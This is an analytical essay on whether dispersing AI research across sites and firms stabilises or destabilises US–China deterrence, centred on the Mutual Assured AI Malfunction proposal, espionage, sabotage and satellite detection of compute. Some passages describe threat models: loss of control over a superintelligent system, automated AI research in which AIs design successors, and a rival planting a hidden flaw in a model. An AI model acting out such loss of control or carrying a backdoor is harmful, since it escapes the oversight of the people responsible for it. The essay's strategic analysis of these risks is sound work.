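# Distributed AI research, espionage and deterrence between the United States and China

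## What distributed AI research is, and why rivals want to see it

Distributed AI research is the development of artificial intelligence (AI) across many organisations, work sites or data centres, rather than in one laboratory with one large computer. It matters in the rivalry between the United States and China because each government wants to know how close the other is to AI that would shift the balance of power. Scattered work is harder to follow than concentrated work. It may also be harder to destroy, even if its locations are known. For example, a project can occupy thirty buildings that are all visible in satellite photographs.

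US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a new dialogue between the United States and China on "superintelligence" should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Trump administration uses that word for AI in general, and the White House says Xi Jinping agreed to it (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Writers on strategy use the word more narrowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and arguments about deterrence concern AI of that kind.

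Does spreading AI research out make the rivalry more stable or less? And does spying on that research help, or does it do harm?

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

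Before a large training run, researchers use smaller experiments to test ideas about how to lay out the network, what data to feed it, and how to keep the training stable. These experiments can cost far more than the final run. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final runs behind its released models. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it explains much of the interest in espionage, since a competitor who learns which experiments worked can avoid most of that spending.

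Training comes next, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers. It needs less computing but a lot of human labour. The developer then builds the model into a product or keeps it for internal use, in which case outsiders learn very little about it.

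These ingredients differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. An idea leaves no physical trace beyond the people who hold it and the messages they send. But few researchers can advance the frontier, and Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Finished weights are even harder to detect. The leading openly published models have weights of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

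Chips are easier to detect when they are running, because they turn electricity into heat. One H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares the power use of a site with hundreds of thousands of these chips to that of a small city, and notes that satellites can easily see the electrical infrastructure such a site needs.

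Smaller computing sites are harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how much harder in *How to Catch a GPU*. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A site a tenth as powerful uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts. They acknowledge that this figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

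Even if the 10-megawatt limit holds, the number of chips needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the necessary computing by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a developer could match it with 10,000 in a little over two years at the slow rate, or in about seven months at the fast rate. A site with 10,000 chips is right at the edge of what satellites can detect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that developers will eventually be able to advance the frontier without big data centres. That point has not come yet. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large sites, and the leading developers keep building bigger ones.

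### Three things called "distributed"

The word covers three arrangements that have little to do with one another.

One form of distributed research is a country with many competing developers. The United States has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on the difficulty of watching a rival's AI work, and China has several leading firms of its own. This hides people and ideas. A foreign service with an informant in one firm may know nothing of a discovery at another, and the home government may not know of it either. This form of distribution requires no new technology and is found in any competitive industry. But it can also expose research. More firms means more places with poor security, which AI Frontiers considers a serious American weakness, and Chinese firms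 increasingly publish their models for anyone to download and study.

A single developer may also work at many sites. OpenAI trains frontier models on supercomputers in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, among other places. This requires only ordinary technology, because separate experiments can run in separate buildings without exchanging data along the way. Outsiders then have trouble telling which project a building serves. Knowing who owns the building may not help. Epoch AI reports in its work on who uses AI chips that SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Even a site full of AI chips running at full power is weak evidence of a frontier project, since Epoch AI judges that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI.

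The third arrangement, distributed training, is the only one that needs new technology. A developer splits one training run across chips at several data centres, which exchange updates over a network. Training normally requires identical chips in near-perfect synchrony. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a method that loosens this requirement so that distant data centres can work on the same model. Google had already trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but the number of data centres and the distances between them are not public.

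Splitting a training run across several sites can hide its chips and power use, but only if each site is small. Satellites start to pick out data centres reliably at about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over sites next to 23 gas power plants, an average of about 430 megawatts per site. An enemy could photograph every one of those sites, though it could not end the run with one strike. To keep each site below the size that satellites reliably detect, the developer would have to split the same run across about a thousand sites.

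### Why a government would want to look

Several American developers say openly that they aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) sets out why this could alarm other governments. A small early lead may compound into a large one. Some authors claim that a state that alone had such AI might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. A government that expects a rival to gain this advantage could fear for its country's survival.

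People disagree about how far Beijing shares this picture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, good intelligence on Chinese laboratories becomes more valuable to Washington, because it could show that the feared race is largely one-sided. China could also worry about an American lead without racing itself. In one invented scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China, which has few chips of its own, threatens war if development continues. The two sides are able to settle because the arrangement lets China check that the American work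 is going slowly.

### Spying to assess, spying to copy, and sabotage

Spies assessing a rival's AI project try to learn how far along it is, what it is for, and when it might succeed. They get some of this from building permits, company documents and satellite images, and the rest from informants and intercepted messages. If they take only this information, they don't disrupt the rival's project or help their own side build better AI.

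Espionage to copy a rival's work does improve the spy's own side. Spies may steal a model's weights, which give them a working model at once, or research ideas, which save them years of experiments. Distillation is a related method, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger model is on sale to the public, this requires no break-in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps a follower catch up, but it cannot by itself put anyone ahead of the leader because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

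Sabotage aims to stop or spoil the rival's work. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possibilities by severity. In the milder cases, insiders tamper with training data, or hackers covertly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The more severe cases are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centres. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each power expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it succeeds.

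In practice, one break-in can serve all of these purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most companies, a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would let a foreign intelligence service watch AI projects. The same access might reveal a schedule, a training recipe, or a way back in for someone who wants to do damage later. A victim who detects the intruder has to guess the purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder puts the theft of weights above ordinary espionage, on the same rung as covert sabotage, although theft leaves the victim's model working. That ranking makes sense as a forecast of how angry the victim will be, but it doesn't distinguish copying a model from damaging it.

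### Deterrence and the two ways of misjudging a rival

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from doing something by making it expect more harm than benefit. The classic nuclear threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which is hard to overlook. With an AI project, the trigger is a research effort getting close to its goal, which is much harder to see. The government making the threat has to attack if its rival goes on and leave it alone if it holds back. It cannot keep to those terms if it cannot tell which the rival is doing.

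A little arithmetic makes the point precise. Suppose that success would be worth G to a state, and that an attack on its project would wipe out this gain and cost a further C. Let d be the chance that the rival detects and attacks a real bid, and f the chance that it attacks when there is no bid at all. Going ahead then yields (1 − d)G − dC on average, and holding back yields −fC. Holding back is the better choice only if

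(1 − d)G < (d − f)C

If G is 100 and C is 50, a rival that catches 90% of bids and attacks without cause 10% of the time deters by a wide margin, with 10 on the left side and 40 on the right. A rival that catches 50% of bids and attacks without cause 30% of the time does not deter, because the left side is 50 and the right is 10. If d and f are equal, no punishment is harsh enough, because restraint doesn't make the target any safer. Deterrence depends on what the target believes d and f to be, so a rival that watches well but keeps its skill entirely secret may get little deterrence from it.

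A false alarm occurs when a government mistakenly concludes that a rival has a threatening project. In an example from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer that it is racing to build superintelligence, but the chips are for a nationwide cloud-computing service. The United States then begins sabotage against a project that does not exist. A missed warning occurs when a government fails to notice a threatening project that does exist, as when American agencies overlook a powerful new model design in a Chinese laboratory. If a government with poor information acts on weaker signs, it will miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, and waiting for stronger signs has the opposite effect. It can reduce both errors only by getting better information.

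Both examples are invented, but they have rough historical counterparts. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the American programme's haste to build the atomic bomb, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). By contrast, the R1 model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek took senior American officials by surprise in January 2025. AI Frontiers takes this as a sign that watching chips and buildings is not enough, since the firm credited better algorithms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites later analysis that a simple extrapolation of known trends could have predicted R1's performance, and it notes doubts about the low training cost reported at the time. On that reading, officials could have anticipated R1 without secret information, and more spying would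 not have prevented their surprise.

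## The argument over deterrence when projects are hard to see

MAIM is the best-known proposal for deterring a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues published it in March 2025. Critics soon asked whether a government could see enough of a rival's work to know when to carry out the threat, and whether the sabotage would succeed.

### The case for mutual sabotage

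If a state close to superintelligence keeps control of the system, it could develop weapons faster than anyone else can respond to them, perhaps including some that locate hidden missile launchers or stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. If it loses control, the system endangers every country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival would fear for its survival in both cases and would act before the project succeeded. The United States considered similar action in the early 1960s, when it seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme.

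They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival that started its own recursion three months later would be behind by thirty months of progress at the old pace.

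The threatened actions escalate from espionage through covert sabotage to missile strikes, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary. The victim of a covert attack may blame bad luck, because training runs go wrong unpredictably even when nobody interferes. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against things unrelated to AI. Both powers should know these steps in advance, so that the victim of a cyberattack doesn't mistake it for the start of a general war.

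Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy to disable. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and adding more later would be harder still. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the long construction.

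Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so they recommend understandings against fortifying data centres. They draw an analogy with the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, which was made because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

All of this concerns one enormous computer, which its owner either leaves exposed or buries. An owner could instead divide the work among many ordinary buildings. The chapter on deterrence mentions less centralised development in one sentence, which suggests that AI inspectors could help "in the far future" when development needs less centralisation. These inspectors would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke agreed limits.

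### What a rival can watch

MAIM relies on governments monitoring computing power, chips and data centres, but the commentary in AI Frontiers began by arguing that these may be poor indicators of how close a project is to superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that a better algorithm, a new model design, or a way to learn from less data could matter as much. The commentary recommended that analysts track all of these, along with talent and energy.

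As evidence for watching chips, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests. They note that the pattern has held while computing power grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. The correlation gives good reason to think that a country with very few chips will not lead. A government considering sabotage would also need to know which of two projects with similar numbers of chips is ahead. The correlation is much less help with that, because even a tenfold difference in computing power is small over so wide a range.

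Deterrence would also be harder if AI advanced very quickly. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A government that saw worrying but unclear signs would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once. If it believed a late response would be useless, it would attack early, and a rival that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first.

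Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. Some sceptics of MAIM accept this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), thinks that the early stages would be slow enough for China to notice, and that a sudden jump would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. If they are right, a government with good sources inside the project would have time to act, but one that still had to find out which of a dozen companies was running the recursion might use up most of those months looking.

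Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That seems right, so critics can't blame MAIM for the whole danger. But a government that follows MAIM still has to use the same poor evidence to decide whether to attack.

The objection most relevant to distributed research is about manpower. Each additional laboratory or work site is another place for an intelligence service to penetrate, and according to AI Frontiers, both countries' services probably lack the staff to cover them all. American agencies may have the harder job, because Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Chinese firms have close ties to their government and must assist it on request, and the Chinese state faces few limits on watching its own people for signs of espionage. These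 are AI Frontiers' judgements rather than measurements. If they are correct, the same amount of dispersal hides Chinese research better than American research. MAIM might then restrain only the United States, because Beijing would know when to attack and Washington would not.

AI Frontiers also objects that AI inspectors do not exist and may arrive only after AI has passed the point at which they were needed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that work since 2025 on checking data centres is promising but at an early stage. They do not address the manpower objection directly. Their closest reply is that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden buildings but a weaker one to the worry about many competing firms, since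 an analyst can count every large data centre in a country without learning which firm has just found a much better training method.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against general deterrence theory. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. The essay is therefore sympathetic to the aim of MAIM, which makes its doubts more interesting. It gives seven conditions for successful deterrence:

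1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a "red line", the limit that triggers a response.
2. The threatening state can monitor that line.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is able to carry out its threat.
5. It is willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks has suggested one example, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. By then the rival may be very close to superintelligence, so a mistake or a delay could be fatal. There may also be no clear moment when the rival crosses the line. AI tools already speed up human researchers, and each new model does somewhat more of the work. A government could tolerate each of these steps and still end up facing the fully automated research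 it had committed to preventing.

Moving the line to an earlier stage, such as training a model able to do this research, creates other problems. A developer can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from intercepted messages and informants. Dispersal would make this harder, because the thousands of AIs in Hendrycks's example could work in several places, and a spy in any one of them would see only a modest research programme.

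MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spying alone. But if the state needs inspections to monitor the red line, its threat is not yet credible enough to obtain them. It could avoid this problem by threatening to attack targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI. MIRI regards this as close to blackmail and without precedent.

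Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to settle what is acceptable, a state can use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

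The comparison with attacks on a power grid is only partly helpful. A government may not know how large a blackout would provoke retaliation, but it can be sure that the other side would notice a large one, so vagueness about the limit does less harm. A secret research programme could pass any reasonable limit without the rival noticing, and the threat would then have no effect.

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. This would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of the benefits of AI. A limit on concentration would miss a project split among small sites, while a limit on manufacture would still catch it, because every site needs the chips and only a few companies can make them.

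### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a government with perfect information needs an attack that works. MIRI doubts that covert sabotage would do more than cause delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if they see something wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. Malicious code aimed at AI chips would have to work on distributed hardware of different types, run by different organisations, some of which could switch off the power before the code reached their machines.

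Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, raised similar doubts in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If both sides made the threat anyway, they would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

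RAND also argues that a threatened state may lose little by continuing its AI programme, because it would lose the programme by stopping just as it would in a successful attack. In the formula from the previous section, C, the additional loss from being attacked, is then close to zero. The right-hand side is therefore also close to zero, and holding back is worthwhile only if an attack is almost certain. To deter the state, the attacker would have to threaten something besides the project, and such threats are at the top of the escalation ladder.

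Hendrycks and Khoja think that threats are useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortifies its project and rejects inspections, other states learn that its intentions are hostile. This last argument is persuasive for a data centre inside a mountain, which has few innocent explanations, but it is weaker for a dispersed project. Companies already use many sites, and some may spread a training run to find enough electricity, so other states could not infer much about their government's intentions.

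In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM is very different from nuclear deterrence. A government can see nuclear missiles coming, knows who fired them, and expects to have enough weapons left to strike back with devastating force. An AI project may be underground or spread over many sites, and its owner may rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even mid-level escalation could be very dangerous for China.

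Hendrycks and Khoja object that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence holds it to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who carried it out. This answers part of the comparison, but MAIM still depends on being able to disable a project, and a rival could rebuild its data centres or relocate its training runs.

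Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later estimated the probabilities behind the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American development by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and he also co-wrote the essay with Wildeford, so the two should not count as independent assessments. Dispersal affects the last two estimates, because it makes a long delay harder to cause and gives Washington less reason to back down. If it reduced each of them to 40%, the total would fall to 11%.

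Delaney therefore argues that those who want MAIM to work should avoid the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and have an alternative to missiles. Delaney advises those who want the United States to race ahead to fortify data centres and invest in distributed training.

### Hiding a project and protecting it

Most of these critics mention dispersal as another reason MAIM would fail. Dispersal makes a project harder for a rival to see and harder to destroy, and the critics tend to treat these two effects as one. Both weaken the threat of sabotage, but they can change the likelihood of an attack in opposite directions.

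Take the threatened state first. The earlier formula assumed that every attack on a real project succeeds. Let s be the chance that an attack actually stops it. Holding back is then the better choice only if

(1 − ds)G < (d − f)C

In the earlier example, the rival that deterred by a wide margin attacked 90% of real bids and 10% of the time when there was no bid, with G at 100 and C at 50. If its attacks always work, the left side is 10 and the right side is 40. If they work only half the time, the left side rises to 55 and the threat no longer deters, even though the rival detects bids as well as before. With these numbers, the threat deters only if attacks succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

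A state that is no longer deterred will go ahead with its project, but its rival may still decide not to attack. Suppose that the rival thinks the chance of a real bid is q, that it would lose L if the bid succeeded, and that an attack would cost it K, mostly through retaliation. Ignoring everything else, attacking is worthwhile only if

q × s × L > K

Suppose L is 100, K is 30, and a harmless project occupies a few vulnerable buildings, where an attack would succeed 90% of the time. If the rival can see the project well enough to put q at 10%, the left side is 9 and the rival leaves the project alone. If the owner then conceals the work without making it sturdier, the rival can no longer rule out a real bid and raises q to 40%. The left side rises to 36, and the rival attacks even though it still thinks the project is probably harmless. If the owner also spreads the work out so that an attack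 has only a 50% chance of succeeding, the left side falls to 20 and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

Concealment without protection is the most dangerous combination in this example. A secret project at two or three sites would come close to it. If a rival discovered the sites, it would know little about their purpose and could still hope to destroy them all. A large project at thirty visible sites is in a much better position, because satellites can reveal its scale and a quick strike is unlikely to end it.

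This reassuring result depends heavily on L. Leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake might put L at 1,000. With q at 40%, even an attack with a 10% chance of success then gives a left side of 40, which exceeds the cost of 30. Protection would not calm such leaders, and they might look for a larger attack. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country, and he cites the view that a small number of explosions could set AI development back by years. The attacker would not need to know where any data centre was, so dispersal, which protects well against precise attacks, would offer little protection against indiscriminate ones like this.

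*Against racing to AGI* warns of a similar move towards violence. If AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system there, perhaps after the rival had begun to hide its work. The paper attributes the resistance to better security, since developers with a great deal at stake would guard their buildings, monitor their staff, and use many AIs to find and fix flaws in their software. It adds that even states with strong cyber forces have seldom caused severe and well-aimed damage through cyberattacks in wartime.

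The effect of dispersal depends on what the developer spreads out. When one training run covers many sites, missiles lose their value before other weapons do. Hacking may remain effective because the sites run related software and exchange updates, so a corrupted update at one site could damage the whole model. Delaney notes that China might also insert a hidden flaw, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use its own model for military purposes. This would work equally well however many sites the run used. Theft also remains possible, and a run over many sites may keep copies of the weights at several of them. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Distributed training alone therefore does not imply that sabotage would fail and lead to missile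 strikes.

AI research is probably harder to stop in a country with many competing firms. The firms don't share a training run, so a saboteur would have to break into each of them, and a missile strike would have to hit all their data centres. If the firms also had excellent security, a frightened rival would have to choose between launching a very large attack and letting the work continue.

The same commenter agrees that a state could undermine MAIM by hardening and dispersing its computing power, but suggests that states which value stability might agree to centralise it. The commenter can imagine governments one day treating a refusal to do so as an act of war. Under such an agreement, companies would have to give up sites that they use for ordinary commercial reasons. Each government would also have to check that the other had no second set of chips elsewhere, which would require the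 kind of inspection that MAIM was supposed to make easier to obtain.

### Resilience instead of threats

Some strategists would rather make projects hard to destroy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on the rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In one, Karl Mueller, who had worked on RAND's commentary, considers how a state could avert an attack on its AGI project. It could threaten to retaliate, though this is difficult if the attack is covert and nobody can prove who was behind it. It could offer the rival something, such as shared technology or more openness. Or it could make an attack unlikely to succeed by hardening its facilities, concealing them, and preparing to recover from damage.

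Mueller then helped to develop the last of these ideas into a national strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever happens and to keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The published summary refers to the resilience of the AI "ecosystem" but does not mention dispersal. Dispersal would be a natural way to achieve that resilience, since Mueller had already included concealment and resilience among his defences, but the summary is not evidence that he and Frelinger recommend it.

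Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants Washington to learn as much as it can about Chinese progress, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare society for accidents and attacks involving AI. To make a first strike unattractive, he recommends active defences, hardened targets, spare capacity and "hiding, concealing and dispersing elements of an AI architecture".

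Hendrycks and colleagues compare a protected AI project to a Cold War missile shield, which would free its owner to attack others. Mazarr compares it to the nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, which gave both sides a reason not to start a war. Neither comparison fits perfectly. A project that could soon produce overwhelming weapons resembles the shield, because protecting the project lets a state escape a balance that had restrained it. If an AI industry supports the economy and the armed forces but gives no one sudden dominance, a state can protect it without threatening its rival's survival.

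Which picture is right depends on how suddenly AI would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. On that view, no single moment justifies a war, and L stays modest. James Fearon's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives him some support, arguing that even AGI could not guarantee the destruction of a well-prepared nuclear force. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, and keep its control systems off any network, and Fearon adds that the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions.

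Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into dominance, and that governments cannot stake their survival on the hope that it won't. Mazarr thinks that neither government currently sees the race this way, but he admits that this could change and that what leaders believe will matter at least as much as the truth. A dispersed project could be stabilizing for years and then become a provocation if either government came to believe in a sudden breakthrough.

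Mazarr would have the United States hide and disperse its own projects while learning everything possible about China's. If China did the same, each side's defences would frustrate the other's search for information, and Mazarr does not resolve this tension. Such mutual secrecy could be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be safer.

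The tension would be smaller if governments hid only what they need to hide. A rival planning a strike needs to know where the chips are, how the power supply is laid out, and where the software is weak, whereas to be confident that it is not about to be overtaken, it needs to know what the most advanced models can do and how fast they are improving. A country could therefore keep its sites secret and still let foreign experts test its models. This is easiest with models that are already on sale, and hardest with the unreleased ones that a rival would worry about most. Without an agreement to show those models, the rival would have to rely on spies, and a spy who can read a laboratory's test results may also be able to find out where its chips are.

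## The argument that spying on AI projects leads to escalation

Under MAIM, governments use espionage both to choose targets for sabotage and to reassure themselves that no sabotage is necessary. AI Frontiers' final objection to the proposal is that spying can itself cause a crisis. This objection matters more when research is spread out, because the less provocative ways of monitoring it become less useful.

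Satellites show buildings and power lines, but in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that developers' progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess. To learn which of a dozen firms has found a better training method, an intelligence service has to recruit someone inside or break into a network. Official contacts also help less when private companies lead much of the most advanced work. These companies often work on different timetables from their governments, so an assurance from Washington may not describe what a company in California is doing.

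The likely result is more spying, with a larger share of it done by hacking, because an intelligence service has to recruit informants one at a time but can use the same software flaw against every firm that runs the software. Whether this leads to escalation depends on what the spies take, what their access lets them do, how the victim responds, and how often operations go wrong.

### Spying that helps the spy catch up

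According to AI Frontiers, there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to win. This worry depends on the same information serving both purposes, and only some of it does. Test scores and launch dates help an analyst assess a project but are of little use to an engineer. A training recipe is useful to both, because the analyst needs to understand the method to judge whether a rival's next model will succeed. A spy who finds the recipe while looking for test scores will probably take it too.

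The spying country must also be able to use what it obtains. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, expects other states to stay close behind the United States because frontier companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers. These states would be held back mainly by a lack of computing power to adapt and run the models, so theft would help them catch up in knowledge faster than in chips.

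Espionage that helps the follower catch up could raise or lower the risk of war. The leader sees its advantage shrinking and may speed up its own work, or attack to keep what is left of its lead. But the follower has less to fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A government that believed this would have little reason to risk war over a rival's temporary lead.

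### Access that also allows sabotage

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) makes the best-developed argument about how spying can be misread. It extends the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations that the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Two countries that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

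According to a review in Lawfare, a state that wants the option of a cyberattack must enter the target's network in advance, and a state that wants only to defend itself also has reason to enter other states' networks. The review adds that every state finds intrusions into its own networks threatening, whatever it does abroad. *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell*, an outline of the book, explains that defenders can use such intrusions to learn what a likely intruder intends, study its tools and prepare countermeasures, and discover whether it has already broken in.

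A hacker's access is also more alarming than most older kinds of spying, because the intruder can use it to launch a later attack and may damage the network by accident. Defense One (2017) gives the example of American implants, pieces of software hidden in Russian networks. Since the implants could do damage, Russia would probably see them as an offensive operation and take "defensive" measures that would threaten the United States.

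A Chinese intelligence service with access to an account on an American training cluster, for instance, might learn when a run will finish. Depending on the account's permissions, the service might also be able to stop the run or alter the training data.

MAIM makes the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage first among the ways to disable a project because saboteurs can use it to choose their targets. If both governments have announced that they will sabotage threatening projects, a government that finds it is being spied on has good reason to treat the spying as preparation for sabotage. Buchanan's two harmless but distrustful states would then describe the United States and China poorly, since each would have said that it might do harm.

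Even so, a victim does not always need to know whether an intruder is a spy or a saboteur. It can usually remove the intruder and repair the flaw, which has far fewer drawbacks than retaliating. Intent becomes important when the victim suspects it has missed other intruders. Spreading research across many sites and developers makes this suspicion harder to dismiss, because each developer must check all its sites and the government must rely on every developer to do so. In a political crisis, leaders who feared that a rival could switch off their AI at any moment might act while it still worked.

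Failing to detect an intruder is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

### Secrecy that leads to more spying

A developer that discovers a spy will probably tighten security. AI Frontiers expects extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, as in the Cold War, and the spread of false information to make projects look less advanced than they are. For instance, China might pretend to be behind to avoid American sabotage. Once Washington suspects such a deception, even accurate signs of slow Chinese progress no longer reassure it, and American agencies have another reason to seek sources inside Chinese laboratories.

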